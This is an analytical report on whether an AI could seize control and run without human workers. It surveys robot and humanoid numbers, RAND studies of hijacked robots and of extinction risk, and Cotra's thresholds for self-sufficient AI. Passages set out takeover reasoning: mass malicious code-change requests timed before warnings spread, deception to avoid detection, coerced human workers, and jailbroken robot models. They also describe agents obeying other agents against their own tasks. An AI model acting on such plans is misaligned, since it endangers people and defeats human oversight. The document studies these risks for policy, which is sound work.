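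An agent can also make many attempts. If one maintainer in 100 would accept a malicious change, and their decisions were independent, an agent that approached 300 of them would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (1 minus 0.99 to the power 300). In practice the decisions would not be independent, because one person can warn the others. A member of the public posted a warning about Mythos 5's code that anyone can read, and maintainers who had seen it would be more careful. The agent would do best to approach everyone before the first warning spread, and software can send 300 messages very quickly.

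None of these cases shows that an AI can keep a large workforce obedient. The TaskRabbit worker did one short job. Mythos 5's false identities drew public suspicion within a day and a half. Delivery and taxi apps direct huge numbers of people, as Daily Planet points out, but a company pays those people, and they can log off. An AI that seized such an app would have to keep paying them and stop the company from taking the app back for as long as it needed the workers.

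The AI agents were much more obedient than the people. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents ran experiments at another agent's request, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. In AISI's test, later agents found and kept using accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. An AI that needed loyal workers might therefore do better with copies of itself than with people, but the copies would need robots to do physical work.

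## Robots and automated industry in numbers

If copies of an AI needed robots today, most of those available would be arms bolted to factory floors. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts factory robots every year. Its latest summary, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), puts the number in use in 2025 at 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots during the year, 59 per cent of them in China.

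These robots are strong, fast and precise, but a typical one does a single job, such as welding the same seam on car after car. It can't move to another part of the factory by itself. An engineer has to reprogram it and rearrange the equipment around it before it can do a different job.

Robots also wear out. Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume* (2026) gives IFR's more exact figures of 5.08 million robots in use, up 9 per cent, and 603,000 installed. The total grew by about 420,000, so roughly 180,000 older robots must have been removed from the count. An AI that took over the world's factories would have to build about 180,000 robots a year to keep the number steady.

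### Vehicles, drones and household robots

Most mobile robots can't handle objects. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, of which 117,500 carry goods. Robots that guide visitors or give information in public places are the second-largest group, and floor cleaners are the third. Consumers bought another 34.2 million robots, mostly for household jobs such as vacuuming. These numbers cover only the 238 suppliers that responded, so the true totals are probably higher.

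Fully driverless cars are much rarer. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, recalled about 3,000 vehicles, roughly its whole fleet, for a software update to change how they behave around school buses. Chinese companies run fleets of a similar size, and all these fleets have probably grown since.

Far more cars can steer and brake by themselves while a driver supervises. Tesla recalled about 2 million of them in the United States in December 2023, again through a software update.

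Americans had registered around 400,000 drones for commercial use by 2025, and the Chinese manufacturer DJI estimated that farmers worldwide were using about 400,000 of its agricultural drones. Military drones are more numerous. Ukraine alone made well over a million in 2024, though most need a human pilot and many fly only once.

Driverless cars also rely on people. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked some streets, partly because they sent more requests for confirmation at once than the company's remote staff could answer quickly.

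### How many humanoids there are

Estimates of humanoid sales vary a lot. For 2025, IFR counted about 7,000. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports the research firm Omdia's estimate of about 13,000. Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025* reports an estimate of about 18,000 from IDC, another research firm. IFR's count is lower partly because it includes only robots taller than 140 cm, and the main model sold by Unitree, the second-largest manufacturer, is about 130 cm tall.

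Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 also vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese manufacturers. IDC's figures, reported in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), imply a world total of about 24,000.

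Even by the highest count for each period, manufacturers shipped only about 48,000 humanoids between January 2025 and June 2026, or about one for every hundred industrial robots.

Manufacturers have much bigger plans. The Chinese company UBTech aimed to produce 10,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. But Counterpoint estimates that it shipped about 1,000 in the first half of the year, according to UDN's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強* (2026), and UBTech's shipment target for its industrial models is 5,000. Renault wants to have ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*.

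### What humanoids do all day

Many of the humanoids sold in 2025 weren't doing productive work. IFR secretary general Susanne Bieller says in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) that research institutions bought them, as did companies that wanted to collect training data for AI. Carmakers were testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of robots in their plants.

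The pattern was similar in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint estimates that over 60 per cent of shipments were for entertainment, research, education and data collection, and 19 per cent for guiding visitors and helping shoppers. Manufacturing accounted for 13 per cent and warehouses for 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots in total.

Smart Analytics Global seems to disagree. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) quotes the firm's founder as saying that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent. The two firms may just be using different categories. Commercial use can include dancing at the opening of a shopping centre, which doesn't teach a robot to do technical work such as repairing a power station.

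The longest trials in factories involved very simple work. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's robot did nothing but place sheet-metal parts for eleven months. It worked for 1,250 hours and loaded 90,000 parts, or one every 50 seconds. Centrum.cz points out that BMW published no comparable time for a person, so the trial shows that the robot can keep working for months but not how its speed compares with a person's.

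City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* compares robots with skilled workers at a Chinese wheel-bearing factory, where 15 humanoids from Leju Robotics load parts into machines. Each load takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15. After about 15,000 practice grasps, the robots succeed more than 98 per cent of the time. In a year they have run for around 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts.

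The 1,000 hours must be the total for all the robots, because 15 robots working 1,000 hours each would have loaded well over a million parts. Each robot therefore ran for about 67 hours on average that year, whereas a full-time employee works around 2,000. A skilled worker could have loaded 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or a little over six weeks.

AgiBot, the largest manufacturer of humanoids, has proposed a measure that would make such comparisons routine. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes it as the number of active robots, *N*, multiplied by their autonomous working hours, *h*, and by an efficiency ratio, *e*, that compares the work they finish with a benchmark:

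*W = N · h · e*

For the bearing factory, *N · h* is about 1,000 hours. The robots averaged 60 parts an hour and a skilled worker could manage 240, so *e* is about 0.25 relative to that worker. *W* is then about 250 hours, assuming nobody was steering the robots remotely. Companies that report only hours or shipments leave out the factor that matters most to a buyer.

Public reports on humanoid robots omit some performance figures. Figure says its robot had few hardware failures at BMW and that the forearm broke most often, according to Assembly Magazine, but the company didn't say how well the robot met the trial's targets. In November 2026 Xiaomi released a video of humanoids sorting car parts for a shift of about eight hours. Playtech's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto* (2026) notes that the company did not publish the number of parts, the error rate or how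 often people stepped in. IFR says that humanoids often still need a person to control them remotely, but gives no figure.

A humanoid system costs between 2.2 and 4.9 million Czech crowns, or roughly $100,000 to $230,000, according to a study that Centrum.cz cites. Nobody has publicly shown that one has paid for itself on a factory line. UBTech says its latest model is 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human worker, and a person has to change the robot's hands between some tasks.

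Even if all 48,000 humanoids worked 20 hours a day at half human speed, they would do the work of only about 60,000 people on eight-hour shifts. That is fewer people than work for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

City News Service reports that humanoids aren't expected to assemble wiring harnesses, weld, paint or polish in car factories for at least eight years. Fixed robots have welded and painted cars for decades, so the delay matters mainly for wiring, because cables bend and people still fit most of them by hand.

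### How far power, data centres, chips and mining run without people

To survive without people, an AI would need the industries that supply its electricity and hardware. All of them are highly automated in some parts but depend on people in others, usually for installation and repair.

Many wind farms, solar farms and hydroelectric stations run with nobody on site. Operators watch them from a distant control room and send technicians when something breaks. A nuclear power station, by contrast, usually employs several hundred people.

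The power grid needs the most workers after a storm. The United States has roughly 120,000 power-line workers. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, about 50,000 utility workers from across the country and Canada helped restore electricity. Drones can find a fallen line, but a crew still has to clear the trees, put up new poles and connect the wires, and the damage is different at every site.

A large data centre typically has between a few dozen and a few hundred permanent staff, and software handles many faults. Meta reported that a 54-day training run for its Llama 3 model, which used 16,384 graphics processors, stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or almost eight times a day. Problems with the processors caused about 59 per cent of the stops. Automated systems dealt with nearly all the stops, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

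Software can't replace a dead processor. If every processor fault in Meta's run had been permanent, about 10 per cent of the processors would have failed each year, and 59 per cent would still work after five years (0.9 to the power 5). Many of the faults were temporary, so the real losses would be smaller. An abandoned data centre would therefore probably lose its electricity or cooling long before it ran out of working processors.

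In a modern chip factory, vehicles on ceiling rails carry silicon wafers from machine to machine, and people rarely touch them. But people still install, adjust and repair the machines, and TSMC employed more than 80,000 people at the end of 2024. The newest lithography machines, which print circuits on the wafers, each arrive in about 250 crates, and about 250 engineers need six months to assemble one. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first factory in Arizona because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. This supports Heninger's point that much of the knowledge is held by particular people and is hard to move.

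Mining companies have automated transport more than any other part of their work. In Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains that staff supervise from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. People still maintain the trucks, lay the track and deal with breakdowns. These mines are unusually modern. Worldwide, about 21 million people worked in mining in 2019, according to the International Labour Organization.

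Job counts don't show how long an industry could run if everyone stayed at home, and owners have little reason to test this on a working plant. The counts also include people whose work an AI could do from a computer, such as accountants and many engineers. An AI without people would need to replace only the physical work, but that includes most of the jobs for which current robots have no measured success rate.

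### RAND's warning about hijacked robots

An AI or a human attacker could also use other people's robots. In a paper for the research organisation RAND, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from hostile control. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An attacker might alter a robot's software or send it malicious instructions that its own AI carries out.

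The paper distinguishes four levels of harm: intimidation, violence, considerable damage and catastrophic damage. A lone criminal might use a hijacked drone to stalk somebody or, in the worst case, cause a single event with mass casualties. An organised group could repeat such attacks. The paper attributes general warfare against a whole country only to states, but adds that a rogue AI might also coordinate large-scale attacks.

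Its main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to nearby oil and gas tanks. Other vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of America's container shipping. Repairs might be slow if robots had already replaced many of the people who knew how to do them.

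The blocked roads are the most believable part of the scenario, since Waymo's cars have blocked streets by accident. The explosives are harder to arrange, because software alone can't obtain them or load them into a van. The attacker needs people or robots to do that, so it matters whether the same robot can move around, handle objects and receive remote commands.

| Machines | Number | Move around freely | Handle varied objects | Accept remote updates |
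|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5.08 million in use | Rarely | A few types, in prepared places | Usually through the factory's network |
| Household robots | 34.2 million sold in 2025 | Around one home | Almost never | Often |
| Robots that carry goods | 117,500 sold in 2025 | Mostly around one site | Rarely | Often |
| Cars with automated steering | Millions | Yes, on roads | No | Often |
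| Commercial drones | At least several hundred thousand | Yes | Rarely | Often |
| Humanoids | Up to about 48,000 shipped from January 2025 to June 2026 | Partly | Poorly | Usually |

Humanoids are the only machines in the table that come close to all three abilities, and there are only tens of thousands of them. Most are in laboratories, showrooms and training centres. They also can't do much with their hands, and many couldn't run a large AI model on their own processors, an ability that RAND's worst case includes. They could still get instructions from a model running elsewhere, but only while connected to it.

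For this kind of robot, RAND's claim is therefore a warning about the future. A software update could make an existing humanoid more capable, as better control software did for the robot arms in Robocurve's experiment. But an update couldn't give the robot a stronger grip, a sense of touch or a bigger battery.

An attacker can hurt people with machines that have no hands, for example by running someone over with a car or flying a drone into a crowd. Millions of cars already receive remote updates that affect how they steer and brake. If an attacker could compromise those updates, RAND's claim about numbers would already be true for serious harm, though the same cars would be almost useless to an AI that had to repair power lines.

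### Security flaws and possible rules

Security researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can take control of such machines. In 2015 two researchers took over a moving Jeep from miles away, and its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In September 2025 other researchers published a flaw that let someone nearby take full control of several of Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids. A hijacked robot could then infect others within range.

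Perlo and colleagues write that commercial robot dogs and driving assistants that contain language models can also be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are instructions worded so that a model ignores its safety rules. In tests, jailbreaks could get robots to do dangerous things that their developers had tried to prevent. Fixing the robot's ordinary software would not remove this weakness, because it is the AI model that accepts the instructions.

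A flaw in one popular model could affect a large part of the world's humanoids. AgiBot shipped around 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and Unitree more than 7,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Together, they shipped about three-quarters of Counterpoint's total. Vermeer and colleagues worry in particular that Chinese control of the market would make espionage and sabotage easier. In July 2026 the American communications regulator restricted the import and sale of certain foreign-made robots (IFR, 2026). The restrictions don't cover American robots, which would be just as easy to hijack if they had the same flaw.

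Most of RAND's proposals concern the robots themselves. RAND recommends that designers build specialised robots with only the abilities the job requires. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can't do much harm even if someone hacks it. A robot that helps elderly people might have a weaker grip, and a household robot might move slowly.

The paper also suggests security rules. Robots could accept software updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, ignore wireless signals from anyone except approved controllers, and have a way to shut down safely. Governments could ban AGI from robots' control software, ban civilian robots that carry weapons, and keep robots away from especially sensitive places.

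Wired updates would make it harder to hijack thousands of robots at once, but they wouldn't help if the attacker had got into the manufacturer's systems. Each robot would then receive the malicious update the next time it charged, probably within a day. The CrowdStrike fault also spread through official updates.

Remote updates also help defenders. The manufacturer of the hacked Jeeps couldn't repair them remotely, so it posted USB sticks to their owners. Tesla could send its 2023 correction to 2 million cars without anyone visiting a garage. If a rule blocked remote updates, manufacturers would need another way to get urgent repairs to robots, or known flaws would stay open for longer.

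Specialised design is a stronger protection, because an attacker who hacks a robot without hands can't give it any. It also costs manufacturers the most, since companies want humanoids because one machine might do many jobs. Vermeer and colleagues accept that few, if any, comprehensive restrictions would leave economic competitiveness unharmed, and that inspectors would struggle to check large numbers of robots. They argue that governments should start early, while designs are still cheap to change. The shipment figures support this argument, because setting rules for robots that manufacturers haven't built yet is much easier than recalling millions that people already rely on.

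## Scenario studies and forecasts of AI without human workers

Future robots could be far more common and capable than those now in factories and showrooms. No experiment can show whether an AI could then kill everyone or keep operating without people, so researchers use scenarios, forecasts and growth models.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's work on hijacked robots, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation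 as extinction, because a few thousand survivors might eventually repopulate the planet.

The team considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. It found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

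The difficulty with disease is reaching the last survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. It would have to kill 99.99995 per cent to leave only 4,000 out of 8 billion. The researchers thought engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone they reached, but that some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to find and kill them another way. The researchers could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, and they did not rule it out.

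Heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, and a few hundred million tonnes could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as calling this a "potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the report's authors were unsure what part AI would play. An AI would have to run chemical plants on a huge scale while hiding their purpose, much like the secret robot factories that Lee finds implausible.

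The team concluded that an AI would need all of the following to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection

To kill everyone, an AI would need to control physical systems and survive without human maintainers. Even an AI willing to destroy itself would have to keep working after society collapsed, because power-station crews would probably die or flee long before the last people in remote places died. It wouldn't have to make new chips, though. A well-supplied site with its own generators might last long enough, but the AI would also need machines that could reach the survivors.

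Three scenarios can't cover everything a very capable AI might try, so the study is weak evidence that no other method exists. It is more useful as a list of obstacles. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics, all of which would help whether the danger came from an AI or from people.

The study is much less reassuring if the AI has already taken power. An AI that people could no longer remove would have no deadline. It could order some people to build robots or weapons, give them a false reason, and wait decades for the results. It also would not have to kill many people to gain control. The Dutch army surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in a raid that killed about one in every 8,000 people in the country.

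But German troops had already invaded the Netherlands, and Germany then needed soldiers, police and officials to hold the country for five years. An AI would likewise need obedient people or robots for as long as its plan took. Having no deadline therefore makes it easier for an AI to kill everyone, though keeping control becomes more important.

### What a self-sufficient AI would have to maintain and build

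RAND requires that the AI outlast its victims. Cotra (2026) sets a much stricter requirement in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A self-sufficient AI would also have to keep making copies of itself indefinitely.

To avoid shutting down, the AI systems would first have to repair and eventually replace their power supply, chips and buildings. They would also have to multiply. They could begin by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips, but those gains would run out. They would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

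To keep growing, the AIs would have to find substitutes for any material or energy source that ran short. They might also need to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry and protect their equipment against solar storms. Cotra thinks this would require science and technology well beyond what people have now.

Cotra's definition depends on what companies have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI might know how to direct robots to repair a power station while people still did the repairs. If those people died, the AI might not have enough robots to take over the work in time. Cotra regards including what companies have installed as a strength. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, with regulation and physical obstacles adding no more than a couple of years.

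Cotra says that the AI industry is lightly regulated and quick to adopt new technology, and that AI companies could take over slower suppliers. Her argument is more believable for chip design than for mining or the power grid. A company that bought a mine would still need permits and would own old equipment designed for human workers. Cotra calls the speed of adoption an open research problem.

It might also be hard to tell when AI had become self-sufficient. Cotra expects a period in which many robots work, people still do a few jobs, and nobody is sure how easily the AI could replace those people.

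An AI could become self-sufficient with human help. Cotra notes that in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the next few years of AI, a hostile AI gets people to provide the infrastructure it needs. She suggests that people could watch for an AI taking steps to depend on them less. But a company automating its factories for profit would take many of the same steps.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In another post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds on the way to AI that has no use for people. Let *Y* be an industry's output with both people and AI, *Y_A* its output if all the people left, and *Y_H* its output if only the AI were removed.

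| Threshold | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *Y_A > 0* | The machines can produce something without people, however slowly |
| Parity | *Y_A > Y_H* | Losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | *Y_A > Y* | The industry would produce more if the people left |

Suppose a factory makes 100 chips a day with people and AI together and 30 with people alone. If it could make 5 with AI alone, it would have reached adequacy. Parity would come when that number passed 30, and supremacy when it passed 100.

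Machines have not reached even adequacy in farming. Without tractors and other machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent, but without people they would fall to zero, because the machines would stand idle. Machines have reached supremacy in chess, where a person paired with a chess program does best by accepting every move it suggests.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, by which she means everything from power stations to chip factories. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and should reach it within a couple of years. She expects parity a couple of years later. She expects supremacy within a year of parity, because there would then be the equivalent of millions of AI researchers instead of thousands.

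She doubts that AI has reached adequacy in research yet. She expects that if AI agents replaced all human researchers today, the agents would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She admits she can't be sure, because no company would hand over its research to agents that might barely manage it. The failures of OpenAI's research agents are consistent with her view.

Cotra expects AI to get from research to production through better learning. The systems that come out of this process would need far less data than current systems to learn new skills, including how to direct robots, mine ore and make semiconductors. To reach adequacy in production, companies would then mainly need to install enough AI and build enough machines for it to operate. If she is right, the shortage of robot data would soon stop mattering. But these systems would still have to practise on real equipment,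 and some trials take a long time. For example, a change to a chip-making process can take weeks to show its effect on finished chips.

Production adequacy is roughly the point at which AI becomes self-sufficient, though an industry that could barely keep running without people might still be unable to grow. Supremacy in production is a much higher bar. Cotra argues that people would then be worse than useless at any physical task whose result an outsider could judge, including fighting. Every country would depend on a fully automated military, so AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

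### Two forecasts and the work in between

Cotra expects self-sufficient AI within 10 years, and she wrote in a January post that it might exist within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a less than 10 per cent chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never does.

The gap between Cotra's and Lee's forecasts is widest about 20 years from now. If the chance were the same every year, Cotra's median of 10 years would give about a 75 per cent chance within 20 years, and Lee's median of 50 years would give about 24 per cent. Lee's own figure is less than half of that 24 per cent because he doesn't think the chance is the same every year. He expects that somebody will first have to finish a long series of engineering jobs.

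Lee's view comes partly from reporting on sidewalk delivery robots. Six years before the conversation, they worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. Their maker is now much bigger, but they still aren't everywhere. He isn't certain why, but suspects a combination of engineering work, maintenance costs and low profits. He draws a similar lesson from Waymo's cars. Ten years ago they handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, and nobody could reliably predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

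Surveys of AI researchers don't help much in choosing between the two forecasts. According to Futures of Intelligence (2026), a 2023 survey gave median dates of 2047 for AI that could do every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. The answers evidently depend heavily on how the question is worded, and neither question singled out robots.

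### Hands and repairs

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful but disagree about why. Cotra suspects the main problem is the software that controls them, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies also fall far short, especially the hands, for reasons similar to Brooks's. The tests in which people successfully steered robots support Cotra's view for simple jobs such as fetching things, but they provide less evidence about skilled handwork.

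Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls as manufacturers gain experience. If nobody could build one at any price, it would be much harder to predict when good hands might arrive. Lee accepts that people could partly work around poor hands. If robots were cheap and reliable, it might be worth redesigning the world's machines with bigger knobs.

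Lee worries at least as much about repairs. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and break down after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He suggests that people may have no technology equivalent to self-repairing tissue, just as engineers can build airliners but not a mechanical bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a real one.

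Lee therefore expects companies to go on using simpler machines, with a person doing whatever the machines can't. A robot bolted to the floor can do 90 per cent of a job cheaply if somebody puts the box of parts next to it. He would see a boom in specialised robots with few humanoids as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will eventually take over the remaining jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

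There are about a hundred industrial robots for every recent humanoid, which fits Lee's view. But the ratio would probably be similar at the start of Cotra's forecast, so the growth in humanoids doing productive work over the next few years will be better evidence than the present total.

AI may be able to do without human workers even if it lacks robots. Cotra can also imagine something like Yudkowsky's laboratory story, in which superintelligent systems direct research that produces tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves. She thinks it is hard to justify giving this a very low probability. Lee agrees that enough clever AI would probably find some alternative to robots, but he thinks it might take decades to develop.

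### What chip workers know

Lee asks what would happen if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine, and much of this knowledge is tacit.

Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on these jobs by then, because automating them is profitable. Cotra also argues that future AI systems may be good enough at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

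Lee questioned whether automation would be so profitable, since most routine work in a chip factory is already automated and removing the remaining people might not make the factory run much faster. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, pointed out that a shortage of trained people makes chip factories hard to build in America. Cotra added that demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC. Lee agreed that building more factories would be profitable but thought the difficulty of passing on expertise might be preventing it.

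Either way, companies have a strong reason to record what their experts know, so Cotra's first answer is persuasive for the chip factories. It is less persuasive for their suppliers, because a factory depends on many thousands of parts and materials, and the maker of an obscure valve has much less to gain from training an AI to do its work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these cases.

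Her answer about trial and error depends heavily on whether people are still alive. If they were, an AI could take as long as it liked to learn, and experts could correct its mistakes. If everyone had died, it would have to finish before its existing chips wore out. If Heninger is right in estimating that AI processors last 5 to 7 years, the AI would have little time for a job that Lee thinks might take the rest of humanity decades, unless it had large reserves of unused chips.

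### How many people an AI needs

Cotra guesses that AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people. Nobody seems to have counted them, and she would like researchers to list every stage of production and record which jobs people do and which machines do. Counting them would be difficult because power stations supply homes as well as data centres, and the people who grow food for chip workers would not be needed if machines replaced those workers.

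She asked Lee whether AI might one day get by with millions of robots and only about a thousand people following its instructions. Lee thought it would need far more people, probably tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't do are spread over the world. If a mine in Chile has a task that only a person can do, somebody has to be in Chile to do it. The same is true of climbing telephone poles, cutting timber and connecting cables in crawl spaces.

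An AI would need more human workers if the work were spread over many distant sites. If robots did 99 per cent of the work of 20 million people, the remaining work would occupy 200,000 people full-time. But if that work were spread over a million sites, and each site needed somebody nearby at all times, the AI would need at least a million people, most of them idle for much of the day. It could reduce the number by moving production to fewer places or flying workers between sites. Both would be easier if it didn't have to supply a human population with anything else.

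The number of human workers an AI still needs determines what kind of control it would need. To keep tens of millions of workers in many countries at their jobs, it would have to govern something like a large state, and strikes or sabotage in one industry could threaten the rest. A few thousand workers could live in a handful of guarded towns. Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. That could happen long before AI needed no workers at all, so she thinks these lower thresholds may matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency.

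### How quickly factories could build the robots

Lee estimated that going from a working prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extend the production trend once everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it has started.

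Suppose that manufacturers make 10,000 suitable robots in the first year and double their output every year. After *n* years, the total they have made is

*N = 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)*

The total passes 100 million in the fourteenth year, after 13 doublings, and a billion in the seventeenth, after 16. Both fall within Lee's range, so his estimate roughly matches yearly doubling.

How soon there would be enough robots depends largely on when the first suitable one arrives. If today's humanoids counted as suitable, making 2025 the first year, manufacturers would have made about 20 million by the end of 2035. That would be enough if Cotra is right that an AI civilisation of reasonable size needs millions of bodies, but not if it needs Lee's figure of 100 million. If the first suitable robot arrives in 2040, the same growth wouldn't produce 20 million until 2050.

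The total also includes robots that have broken down. If output doubles every year and each robot works for *L* years, the share still working is about 1 − 2^(−L). With a five-year lifespan, that is more than 95 per cent. Durability matters much more after growth stops. The table assumes that manufacturers reach the fourteenth year's output of about 82 million robots and then stay at that level.

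| Working life of each robot | Share of all robots still working in year 14 | Number working after output levels off |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1% | 1.6 million |
| One year | 50% | 82 million |
| Five years | 97% | 410 million |
| Ten years | More than 99% | 820 million |

If each robot lasted a week, manufacturers would have to make 5.2 billion a year to keep 100 million at work. Reaching that output at the same rate of growth would take 19 doublings. Repairs could extend the robots' lives, but other robots would have to do them. Lee argues that breakdowns wouldn't matter much if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, because it could keep replacing them.

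Actual robot production might grow faster or slower than doubling once a year. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and had been doubling output every six months. If this continued, manufacturers would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because it starts from a tiny number and few buyers wanted the robots for real work.

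They also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027. A new factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The parts most likely to run short are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Their basic humanoid needs six of one common type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any.

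They conclude that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The higher figure would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Making more than 15 million a year would require unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands, because a dexterous hand needs many more small gears.

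If manufacturers reached 10 million robots a year and then doubled output annually, the total would pass 100 million around the end of 2033, much sooner than Lee expects. However, the scenario begins with a leap in ability that Lee doubts will come soon, and Denain and Rivière don't estimate how likely that leap is. They also leave out robots that build other robots and a superintelligent AI that manages the work, both of which could speed up production.

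### Models of an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, centres on robots that build other robots. The paper, which they call a rough research note, describes three stages.

In the first stage described in *The Industrial Explosion*, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how to do it. Davidson and Hadshar guess that workers would become twice as productive, that organisations would run three times as well, and that twice as many people would do manual work. Multiplying these gives a twelvefold increase, which they round to about ten. They think this could happen within a few years. An economy growing by 10 per cent a year would take 24 years to expand tenfold, and would need to grow by 58 per cent a year to do so in five.

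In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar think that if AI could do all the mental work, robots and factories built with current physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year. By comparison, the number of robots in the world's factories recently took nearly seven years to double. In the third stage, nanotechnology would eventually cut the doubling time to days or weeks.

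Damon Binder, who studies risks from AI and biology at the funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure for ordinary industry. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

A short formula shows what yearly doubling requires. Let *a* be the value of new machinery that one dollar's worth of machinery makes in a year, and let *δ* be the share that wears out. The doubling time in years is

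*T = ln 2 / ln(1 + a − δ)*

If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, the total stock has to make 1.1 times its own value in new machinery to double in one year. If it made only 0.3 times its value a year, doubling would take 3.8 years. The doubling time depends on what counts as machinery. A robot assembly line might pay for itself quickly, but the calculation should also include the mines, power stations and chip factories that supply it, which cost a lot and take years to build.

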